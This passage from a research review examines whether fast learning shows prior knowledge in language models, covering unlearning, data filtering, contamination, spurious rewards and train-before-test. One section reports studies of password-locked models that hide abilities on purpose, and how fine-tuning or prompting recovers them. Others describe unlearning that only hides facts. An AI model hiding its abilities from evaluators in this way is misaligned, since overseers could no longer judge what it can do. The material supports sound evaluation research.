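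One such model may not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) therefore trained several models from scratch without the removed data and used the variation among them as the standard for comparison. In many cases, the internal representations of unlearned models differed from those of the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from each other, even though output tests suggested that the unlearned models had forgotten the data.

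How much an unlearned model recovers also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models recovered more after training on sentences with a similar structure to the removed ones than on sentences about the same topic. A researcher who chose text by topic alone could therefore underestimate how much a model had kept.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a model has lost material when developers have deliberately tried to slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to make relearning take as long as possible. If a model relearns slowly after this method is applied, it may have lost the material, or it may just have become harder to train.

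### Testing facts left out of the retraining

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) apply an unlearning method to a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others, which avoids measuring how fast the model learns.

Suppose researchers make a model unlearn the years of 785 events, then retrain it on 628 of them and ask about the other 157. The 628 dates don't reveal the rest, so if the model gets most of the 157 right, the answers must have stayed in its weights. Retraining presumably undid a general tendency to withhold or scramble this kind of answer.

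This is stronger evidence than fast relearning. When a model relearns the same facts it is tested on, some of the improvement comes from the retraining data, and the researcher has to decide how fast is too fast for new learning. With separate test facts, the retraining data can't supply the answers, however long the training lasts. The researcher can therefore train longer and try more settings, which makes the test harder to defeat with methods that slow training down. Deeb and Roger tried this test on a model protected by one such method and recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original.

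They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trained the model away from the correct text, one disrupted its internal activity on the topic, and one trained it on wrong answers. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method when the unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge.

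The recovery rate makes the remaining knowledge look somewhat larger than it is, because the questions had four possible answers and guessing gets 25% of them right. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model 53%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. Counting only the points above guessing, the unlearned model has recovered 28 of 35, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

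Deeb and Roger also checked whether a model could infer the test facts from the retraining facts. They invented random birth years for random names and trained a model on only some of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, a little above guessing, and some of the difference could come from choosing the best of many training settings.

Deeb and Roger then used fine-tuning to teach a model all the birth years and tried to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for the method that disrupted internal activity, but below 35% for the other two. Since the original model scored at most 100%, these models scored below 35% after retraining, not far from the 31.2% of a model that had never learned the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does, so unlearning can reverse it more easily. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026)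 similarly found that models that handle both pictures and text forgot pre-trained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

Some experiments, like the multiplication one in *Bits That Count*, teach a model a skill and then measure how fast it learns a related task. Their results may not apply to knowledge from pre-training, which may behave differently from knowledge gained in recent fine-tuning.

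A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. To see how well the test detects selectively hidden facts, Deeb and Roger made a model that hid certain birth years but not others. They taught it the years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, so the first half should still have contained the information. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%.

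The method also works better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that an ability like programming would be hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. If a model trained on some programming problems then solves different ones, it may have recovered an old skill or learned a new one. Few-example learning curves have the same ambiguity, which is why they need the controls described earlier.

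### Models that never had the material

For real facts, the ideal comparison is a model of the same design, pre-trained the same way but without the material in question. Few researchers can afford to make one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data. For others, they filtered out documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which in the strictest version removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. They measured that knowledge with a public set of questions that serve as a harmless proxy for it.

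O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that this is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. One would expect this difference if those safeguards mostly hid the knowledge, while the filtered models had to learn it.

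Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence because it retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which should contain little of the removed material. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve, but models that were pre-trained on the full data and given a safeguard afterwards soon began to answer the questions again. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the retraining data can hardly have supplied the answers, so most of them must have come from the weights.

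The filtered models lacked particular facts but still knew enough biology to understand them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one.

The multiple-choice scores need careful interpretation, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a test that scored each answer separately, so a model couldn't compare the options.

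*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a smaller but lasting difference in models that predict the effects of changes to proteins. It compared models with 3 billion parameters, pre-trained with or without data on viruses and then fine-tuned in the same way. The score was the correlation between the models' rankings and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the model pre-trained with virus data scored 0.063 higher on viral proteins kept out of fine-tuning. On other proteins its lead was 0.010, small enough to be chance. Since the lead was clear only on viral proteins, better general learning ability is unlikely to explain it.

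However, a model can quickly catch up on material that its developers removed. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's pre-training data and then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. That is about 0.0005% of the amount of pre-training text.

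This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. *DETER* measured the loss on medical papers, which probably depends in large part on vocabulary and style that a model can pick up from a few papers. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, and a model could learn to write like a biologist without knowing them. The filter in *DETER* may also have missed some medical text. But to a researcher who saw only the filtered model's loss, its fast fall would have looked like evidence that pre-training had included plenty of medical text.

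The same experiment included a model whose developers had filtered the data and also trained it during pre-training to resist learning medical text. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the same loss, about 21 times as many as the model with filtering alone. Neither model had learned medicine from its ordinary pre-training data, so the extra tokens mostly reflect resistance to training rather than a difference in prior knowledge.

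## When does learning speed mislead?

A model can learn a task quickly without having the skill the task is meant to test, in which case a researcher who relies on speed will overestimate what pre-training taught the model. The researcher will underestimate it if the model has the skill but learns the task slowly, which can also happen.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model knows where "ever" can appear in an English sentence. "No girl ever played" is grammatical, but "a girl ever played" is not. If every grammatical sentence in the probe dataset contains "no" or "not", a model can get a perfect score by looking for those words. It would fail only on a sentence like "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", where "not" is in the wrong place to make "ever" acceptable.

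Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied when models rely on shortcuts like this. They built 20 datasets in which a grammatical rule always gave the right answer. A shortcut also gave the right answer, except in contrary examples, which made up 0% to 50% of the training set. They also trained each model to detect the rule and the shortcut separately, and used codelength to measure how easily it learned each.

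The easier the rule was to learn compared with the shortcut, the fewer contrary examples a model needed before it followed the rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the rule's relative ease and the number of examples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-2, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. When the rule was easier than the shortcut, models followed it even without contrary examples.

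A simpler experiment shows how large the effect can be. Lovering and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to classify lists of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the rule was that the list contained a 1, which took 0.29 kilobits to learn, the network followed the rule instead of the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the rule was that the first and last numbers matched, which took 398 kilobits, the network still made many mistakes even when a large share of the examples did.

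BERT and T5 learned all 20 grammatical rules with over 99% accuracy when no shortcut was available. A model that relies on a shortcut may therefore still be able to learn the rule. Lovering and colleagues did not show that ease of learning causes a model's choice between the rule and the shortcut, because they did not vary how easily the model could learn a feature and check whether its choice changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to training with rewards.

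Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the amount of pre-training affects which of two rules a model uses. They took versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words and fine-tuned each one on sentences that both rules classified equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers.

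Nearly all the models could learn either kind of rule when only one fit the training examples. When both fit, the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial rule. The model pre-trained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical one more often, though far from always. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features from fairly little text but need much more text to learn to prefer them.

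Models pre-trained on 1 billion words began to favour the grammatical rule over the superficial one when between 10 and 30 of the 10,000 training examples contradicted the superficial rule. Models pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100 such examples, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never switched completely. The models rarely relied on a superficial rule based on sentence length, but they strongly preferred one based on whether a sentence was written in title case.

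The remedy is to include test questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and to report the score on those questions separately. This works only for shortcuts the researcher has thought of. A baseline without pre-training can reveal that a dataset is easy even if nobody knows why.

### General learning ability

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet argues that a high score on a single task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. On this view, a steep learning curve can be evidence that a model is good at learning, whereas the argument from speed treats it as evidence that the model already had the skill.

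Researchers who use learning speed to compare prior knowledge have to account for differences in learning ability. If they want to compare learning ability instead, they have to make prior knowledge as equal as possible. Chollet therefore designed coloured-grid puzzles that should require only basic concepts, such as objects and counting.

When Ghosh and colleagues put examples of an invented language in the prompt, some families of models did much better than others. With a real language, a researcher might have mistaken that gap for a difference in knowledge.

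A researcher can address this problem with the second, unfamiliar task suggested earlier for model A. Suppose 32 examples raise A's score by 40 points on age comparisons and by 35 points on an invented task. Then most of its speed on age comparisons probably comes from general learning ability. If A gains only 5 points on the invented task, prior knowledge of ages is a much better explanation. This comparison assumes that the two tasks are equally hard to learn, which the researcher can check by training a new network, with no pre-training, on each task.

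### Test questions seen in pre-training

A model may also do well because the test questions were in its pre-training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving models the first part of a mathematics problem and letting them continue. A model that wasn't trained on the problem can't reliably predict which numbers come next.

The test described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete problems from their first 60%, used MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems. Given the same share of each problem, the model completed 42% of those from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 20% of those from the 2024 AIME, a harder one. It completed 0% of those from the 2025 AIME and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after the model's release. With only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, it still gave the correct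 final answer 41.2% of the time.

Such a model may need only a few training examples before it starts to recite the answers, and its learning curve would then look like that of a model that can do the mathematics. The best remedy is to write or generate new test questions after pre-training has finished. If a model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some of the old ones.

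### Gains from examples without information

In some experiments, scores rise even though the examples carry little or no information about the right answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, from 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, this barely lowered the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still showed what the input text looked like, which labels were possible and how to format the answer.

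On those tasks, the models can't have gained much from learning which label went with which text in the prompt, so they must have relied mostly on what they had learned in pre-training. But the result doesn't show that models always ignore the labels, and it may not hold for tasks that are new to them, such as the invented languages.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something similar when they trained models' weights. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems but replaced the rewards for correct answers with worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before this training, and its score rose with every kind of reward:

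| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to help models from other families. Two versions of OLMo-2, for instance, improved substantially only when the rewards were informative. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit of writing Python code in the middle of a solution. The models had no way to run the code, so they made up its output as well. Here is how often five models did this on MATH-500 before training, and how well they did with and without it, in percent:

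| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when made to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

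The last column gives the results when Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, that sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, while Llama's score fell by more than 20. Training with random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained Python from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the model's gain came from problems where it had switched from ordinary language to Python.

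So the training seems to have increased how often the model used a method it already had. Python can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the chosen wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model's gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as less repetition.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pre-training. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in ability. Both can be true, because a model can score higher by choosing a better method without learning any new mathematics.

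### The dispute over memorised answers

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen mainly because of memorised answers rather than mathematical ability. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 of each kind for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they rewarded only wrong answers, performance soon collapsed.

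Shao and colleagues' competition results fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, parts of which the model could recite. On the 2025 AIME, which it could not recite, rewards that did not depend on the correct answer changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

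Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation in the probabilities that models assign to text. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, the probability it assigned to the correct MATH-500 answers kept rising, while the probability of the text as a whole fell. For Llama 3.1 8B, both fell. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's score rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Because the model had not memorised those questions, Yan and colleagues suggest that this small gain came from better formatting or latent ability.

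They also traced the recall of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20. For that analysis, they counted a question as memorised if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes part of what they wanted to show, since a model can also start answering correctly because it uses a better method.

Other results suggest that memorised answers aren't always necessary for random rewards to help. Mao and colleagues got large average gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic, though only in some runs. Wu and colleagues' problems had long decimal answers and may just have been too hard for random rewards to help.

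Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue more directly that contamination (the presence of test questions in the pre-training data) can't explain the gains. They gave random rewards to a stronger version of Llama, trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. But they report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment doesn't rule out memorisation. They also found that a smaller Qwen model gained less, though it too may have memorised test questions. That suggests memorisation is not enough to produce the gains, but it may still be necessary for some of them.

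It is also unclear how random rewards can move a model in a consistent direction, since they discourage a good answer as often as they encourage it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a word, usually to 20% either way. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two words. The first has a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards give it little net push in either direction. The second has a probability of 0.85, so its upper limit is 1.02. No probability can be that high, so the rule never limits the word's rise, and the net push is upwards. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, whether a useful method or a memorised answer.

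Chen and colleagues dispute this too. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen consistent gains only with clipping. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the effect of clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the rest of the signal is random and tends to cancel out, while the small effect of clipping can add up over many steps if it always pushes in one direction.

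Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to models that usually answer correctly. But by their formula, random rewards cancel, on average, all the useful signal that correct rewards would give, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why stronger models have steadier scores, but not why those scores rise.

Whatever the mechanism, a gain from random rewards is good evidence that most of what the model needed for its higher score was already in its weights. The gain does not show whether this was a general skill, a preference for a better method or a set of memorised answers. Testing the model on new questions can rule out memorised answers.

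The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference recommends training with random or wrong rewards as a standard control. Judged against such a control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from correct rewards clearly depended on the rewards being correct.

### Slow learning despite the skill

A model that already has a skill may learn slowly because the format is unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they put the questions in the official chat layout, which was not in its pre-training data. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without that layout. Shao and colleagues raised the same model's starting score by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

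The output format can also affect learning speed. In the experiments with shortcuts, T5 needed more contrary examples than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Lovering and colleagues suspect this was because they gave T5 a new output layer, although it had learned to answer in words during pre-training. They could not check because they had trouble training T5 to answer in words. A researcher should try several formats before training, including one the model knows well, and give every model in a comparison the same number of attempts.

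Poor training settings can also hide a skill. The answer to one of the new arithmetic problems was 8586.00036544592, and a model will almost never get every digit right. Wu and colleagues found that training was unstable when only exact answers earned a reward, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct answer. For this problem, an answer of 8586 earns a reward of almost 1, and 8500 earns about 0.5. With partial credit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. A researcher who used only the stricter reward might have concluded that the model couldn't learn these calculations.

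To catch this problem, the researcher can check whether the model is learning its training examples at all. The researcher can also check whether the same settings work on a task the model is known to be able to do, using several random seeds.

Training too few parameters can have the same effect. The smallest adapters in *How Low Can You Go* helped Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't mean that Llama had no latent ability. To check, one can repeat the run with a larger adapter and the same examples. If the score rises sharply, the first adapter was probably too small, although a larger adapter can also learn more from the same data.

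Finally, the labels may conflict with what the model learned before. Suppose a model can compare ages, but the probe dataset swaps the words "older" and "younger". If the model gives the word it expects a probability of 90%, each swapped label at first takes 3.3 bits to encode, compared with 1 bit for a model that only guesses. The model that can compare ages has to unlearn this expectation, so it may learn the new labels more slowly.

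A starting score far below chance is a sign of this problem. On a test with two possible answers, a model without the skill should score about 50%, but one that reliably applies it the wrong way round might score 10%. RoBERTa-Large's 12% on the questions about years of birth is a similar case. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" avoid the conflict, but the model then needs some examples to learn what they mean.

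### Models that hide a known ability

With an ordinary model, researchers often can't tell whether slow learning means that an ability is missing. Some therefore build models that have an ability but show it only when the prompt contains a password. They can confirm the ability with the password, then test whether a method finds it without the password.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied models with deliberately hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully restored the hidden ability. Training on one hidden ability could also restore others. When no demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning often worked instead, but less reliably. This could be a problem when a model's abilities exceed those of the people who would write the demonstrations.

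*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared more methods and added a kind of model that hides its ability more robustly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability of the more robust models. Combining methods seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

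These results support fine-tuning as a way to find latent abilities, and they show that failure with prompts alone is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Researchers could also test their procedure on such models, whose hidden abilities are known, before applying it to an ordinary model. If 32 examples don't restore a known ability, a flat curve after 32 examples on another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing there.

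This kind of test checks for only one of the two errors. A method that restores a hidden ability might also teach the ability to a model that never had it, so researchers need to train a model without the ability on the same examples. The researchers also hid these abilities on purpose, using fine-tuning, and an ability that a model fails to show for some other reason may be easier or harder to bring out. Deeb and Roger, for example, found that some unlearning methods removed facts learned in fine-tuning much more thoroughly than facts learned in pre-training.

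### How the test changes the model

Fine-tuning also changes the model whose knowledge the researcher wants to measure. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on several tasks with different amounts of data. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had changed places. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, and the classifier scored 83.2% on BERT's last layer before any fine-tuning. These are its scores afterwards, in percent:

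| Fine-tuning task | 1,000 examples | 7,000 examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (364,000 examples in full) | 80.2 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (393,000) | 80.1 | 74.4 | 63.7 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (8,500) | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

On the first two tasks, more fine-tuning data made it harder for the classifier to detect swapped words. After BERT was fine-tuned on all the question pairs, the classifier did little better than guessing. BERT may not have lost the information completely, because a linear classifier can read information only in certain forms. The change was also much smaller in the lower layers.

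On the third task, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Noticing swapped words helps a model judge whether sentences are grammatical, and 1,000 examples were enough to raise the classifier's score by about 5 points. If a researcher had used those examples to test whether BERT could already detect swapped words, BERT would have learned some of the skill during the test.

Mehrafarin and colleagues then tested whether the damage came from the variety of examples or from the number of updates to the weights. They trained one model once on all the question pairs, and another on 7,000 pairs for the same number of updates. The classifier scored 73.3% on the first and 73.2% on the second, so the damage appears to come from the number of updates. They ran most of these experiments only once, but repeated runs gave results within about a point of each other.

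A small training set doesn't guarantee a small change to the model, because a researcher may train it on the same 32 examples hundreds of times. The change can also be hard to undo. After BERT had trained on all the pairs of questions, fine-tuning it on a similar task with only 3,600 examples did not restore its earlier score on swapped words. Researchers can look for such side effects by running the same classifier on the model before fine-tuning and at each point on the learning curve.

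## Should models be compared after the same small amount of training?

One model may score higher than another because it knows more, or because its developers gave it more practice with that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task". Developers may, for instance, add questions and answers to the pre-training data, or choose the data that gives the best scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the test questions. It makes scores hard to compare, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating. They suggest giving every model the same training on the task before scoring it, a method now called train-before-test.

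### Equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pre-trained models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In late 2023, developers began to report putting test-like material into pre-training, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. Among models pre-trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

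They conclude that the newer models mainly had more practice. But the newer models might really have been better at mathematics, and the older ones might have learned what they lacked from 600,000 problems, just as model B caught up with model A after 4,000 examples.

Better evidence for MMLU comes from an experiment that changed the questions instead of the models. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. The researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and the newer models' lead nearly vanished. Two other benchmarks, one on school science and one on common sense, normally use this second method. The newer models had no clear lead on either until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers. Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.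 Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, since the lead depended on the format.

Equal practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21.

### Agreement between rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples. They measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

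The average tau was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, about 88% of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks with fine-tuning, compared with 76% without it. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised tau only to 0.61.

Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones at nearly everything. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, tau was usually much lower:

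| Parameters, in billions | Tau without fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A tau of 0.28 means the two rankings agree on 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A developer choosing between several 7-billion-parameter models therefore can't rely much on a ranking from a different task, even when the models have had equal training.

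Rankings on different subjects also shouldn't necessarily agree. If one model is better at medicine and another at mathematics, the rankings should differ, and heavy fine-tuning could hide the difference by teaching each model what it lacked. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that fine-tuning didn't simply create the common ranking. Before fine-tuning the models, they measured how well each one predicted text written after its release. Among models that developers had not trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau of 0.78). The common ranking therefore seems to reflect the general quality of a model's pre-training, but this doesn't show whether fine-tuning also erased real differences between subjects.

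### Training on the test questions

Train-before-test needs training data, and many benchmarks have none. The choice of data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

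This is a serious objection to treating the score after fine-tuning as a fixed property of a model. It is less clearly an objection to comparing models, because poor training data might lower all their scores by similar amounts. Wang and Heckel's experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show how much the choice of data changes rankings.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one labelled example:

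1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the task requires.
2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. Training rewards the answers that match the most common one, whether or not it is correct.
3. The researcher scores the model on the same test questions, using the correct answers for the first time.

The second step resembles the experiment in *Spurious Rewards* in which rewarding a model for giving its most common answer improved its score almost as much as rewarding it for correct answers.

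With this method, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, these versions led by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished after the new training. One exception, a version trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek R1, kept a consistent lead.

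A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar result. Its published score on MATH-500 was 0.6%, and a fine-tuned version's was 50.0%. After the new training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. One labelled question can hardly have taught the first model that much mathematics, so it probably had most of the ability already. But the fine-tuned version's score fell, which suggests that the published tests used different conditions, and this may partly explain why the gap narrowed. For Qwen, memorised answers to MATH-500 may also have helped.

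The method also raised scores on a medical benchmark in which models read a patient's records and give a diagnosis. Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%.

Training on the test questions could make a model better only at those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so this kind of overfitting seems to have been small.

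A greater danger is that the most common answer may be wrong, and training then makes the model repeat the mistake. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled example on the medical benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. The method is also poorly suited to programming, because two correct programs may look different, which makes a majority vote of little use.

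Wang and Heckel found that scores changed by less than 1% when they picked a different labelled example, and they contrast this with the 16% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because replacing one example is a much smaller change than replacing a collection of 1,000.

### Checkpoints of the 801 model

Developers can also use equal training to judge a model while they are still pre-training it. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 801-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pre-training and fine-tuned 23 of them on the same mixture of mathematics, science, code and instructions. They call this "Tiny-SFT", although the mixture's 6.33 billion tokens are small only compared with the 11.8 trillion tokens of pre-training.

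The pre-trained checkpoints' scores sometimes stood still while the scores after fine-tuning kept rising:

| Pre-training tokens | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 7 trillion | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion | 65.21 | 72.93 |

A developer who looked only at the first column of scores might have stopped pre-training too early. (The first two checkpoints had two passes through the fine-tuning data and the last two had one, so the pairs aren't comparable with each other.)

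Fine-tuning also changed which checkpoints ranked highest. The correlation between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for 10 later ones. The later checkpoints' scores before fine-tuning were all within 1.3 points of each other, so small random errors could easily reorder them, which may partly explain the lower correlation.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so chance could also have affected the scores after fine-tuning. But those scores rank the checkpoints almost exactly by how much pre-training they had received, which would be unlikely to happen by chance alone. The rank correlation between score and amount of pre-training, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.96 in both groups after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it is about 0.84 in the earlier group and 0.42 in the later one.

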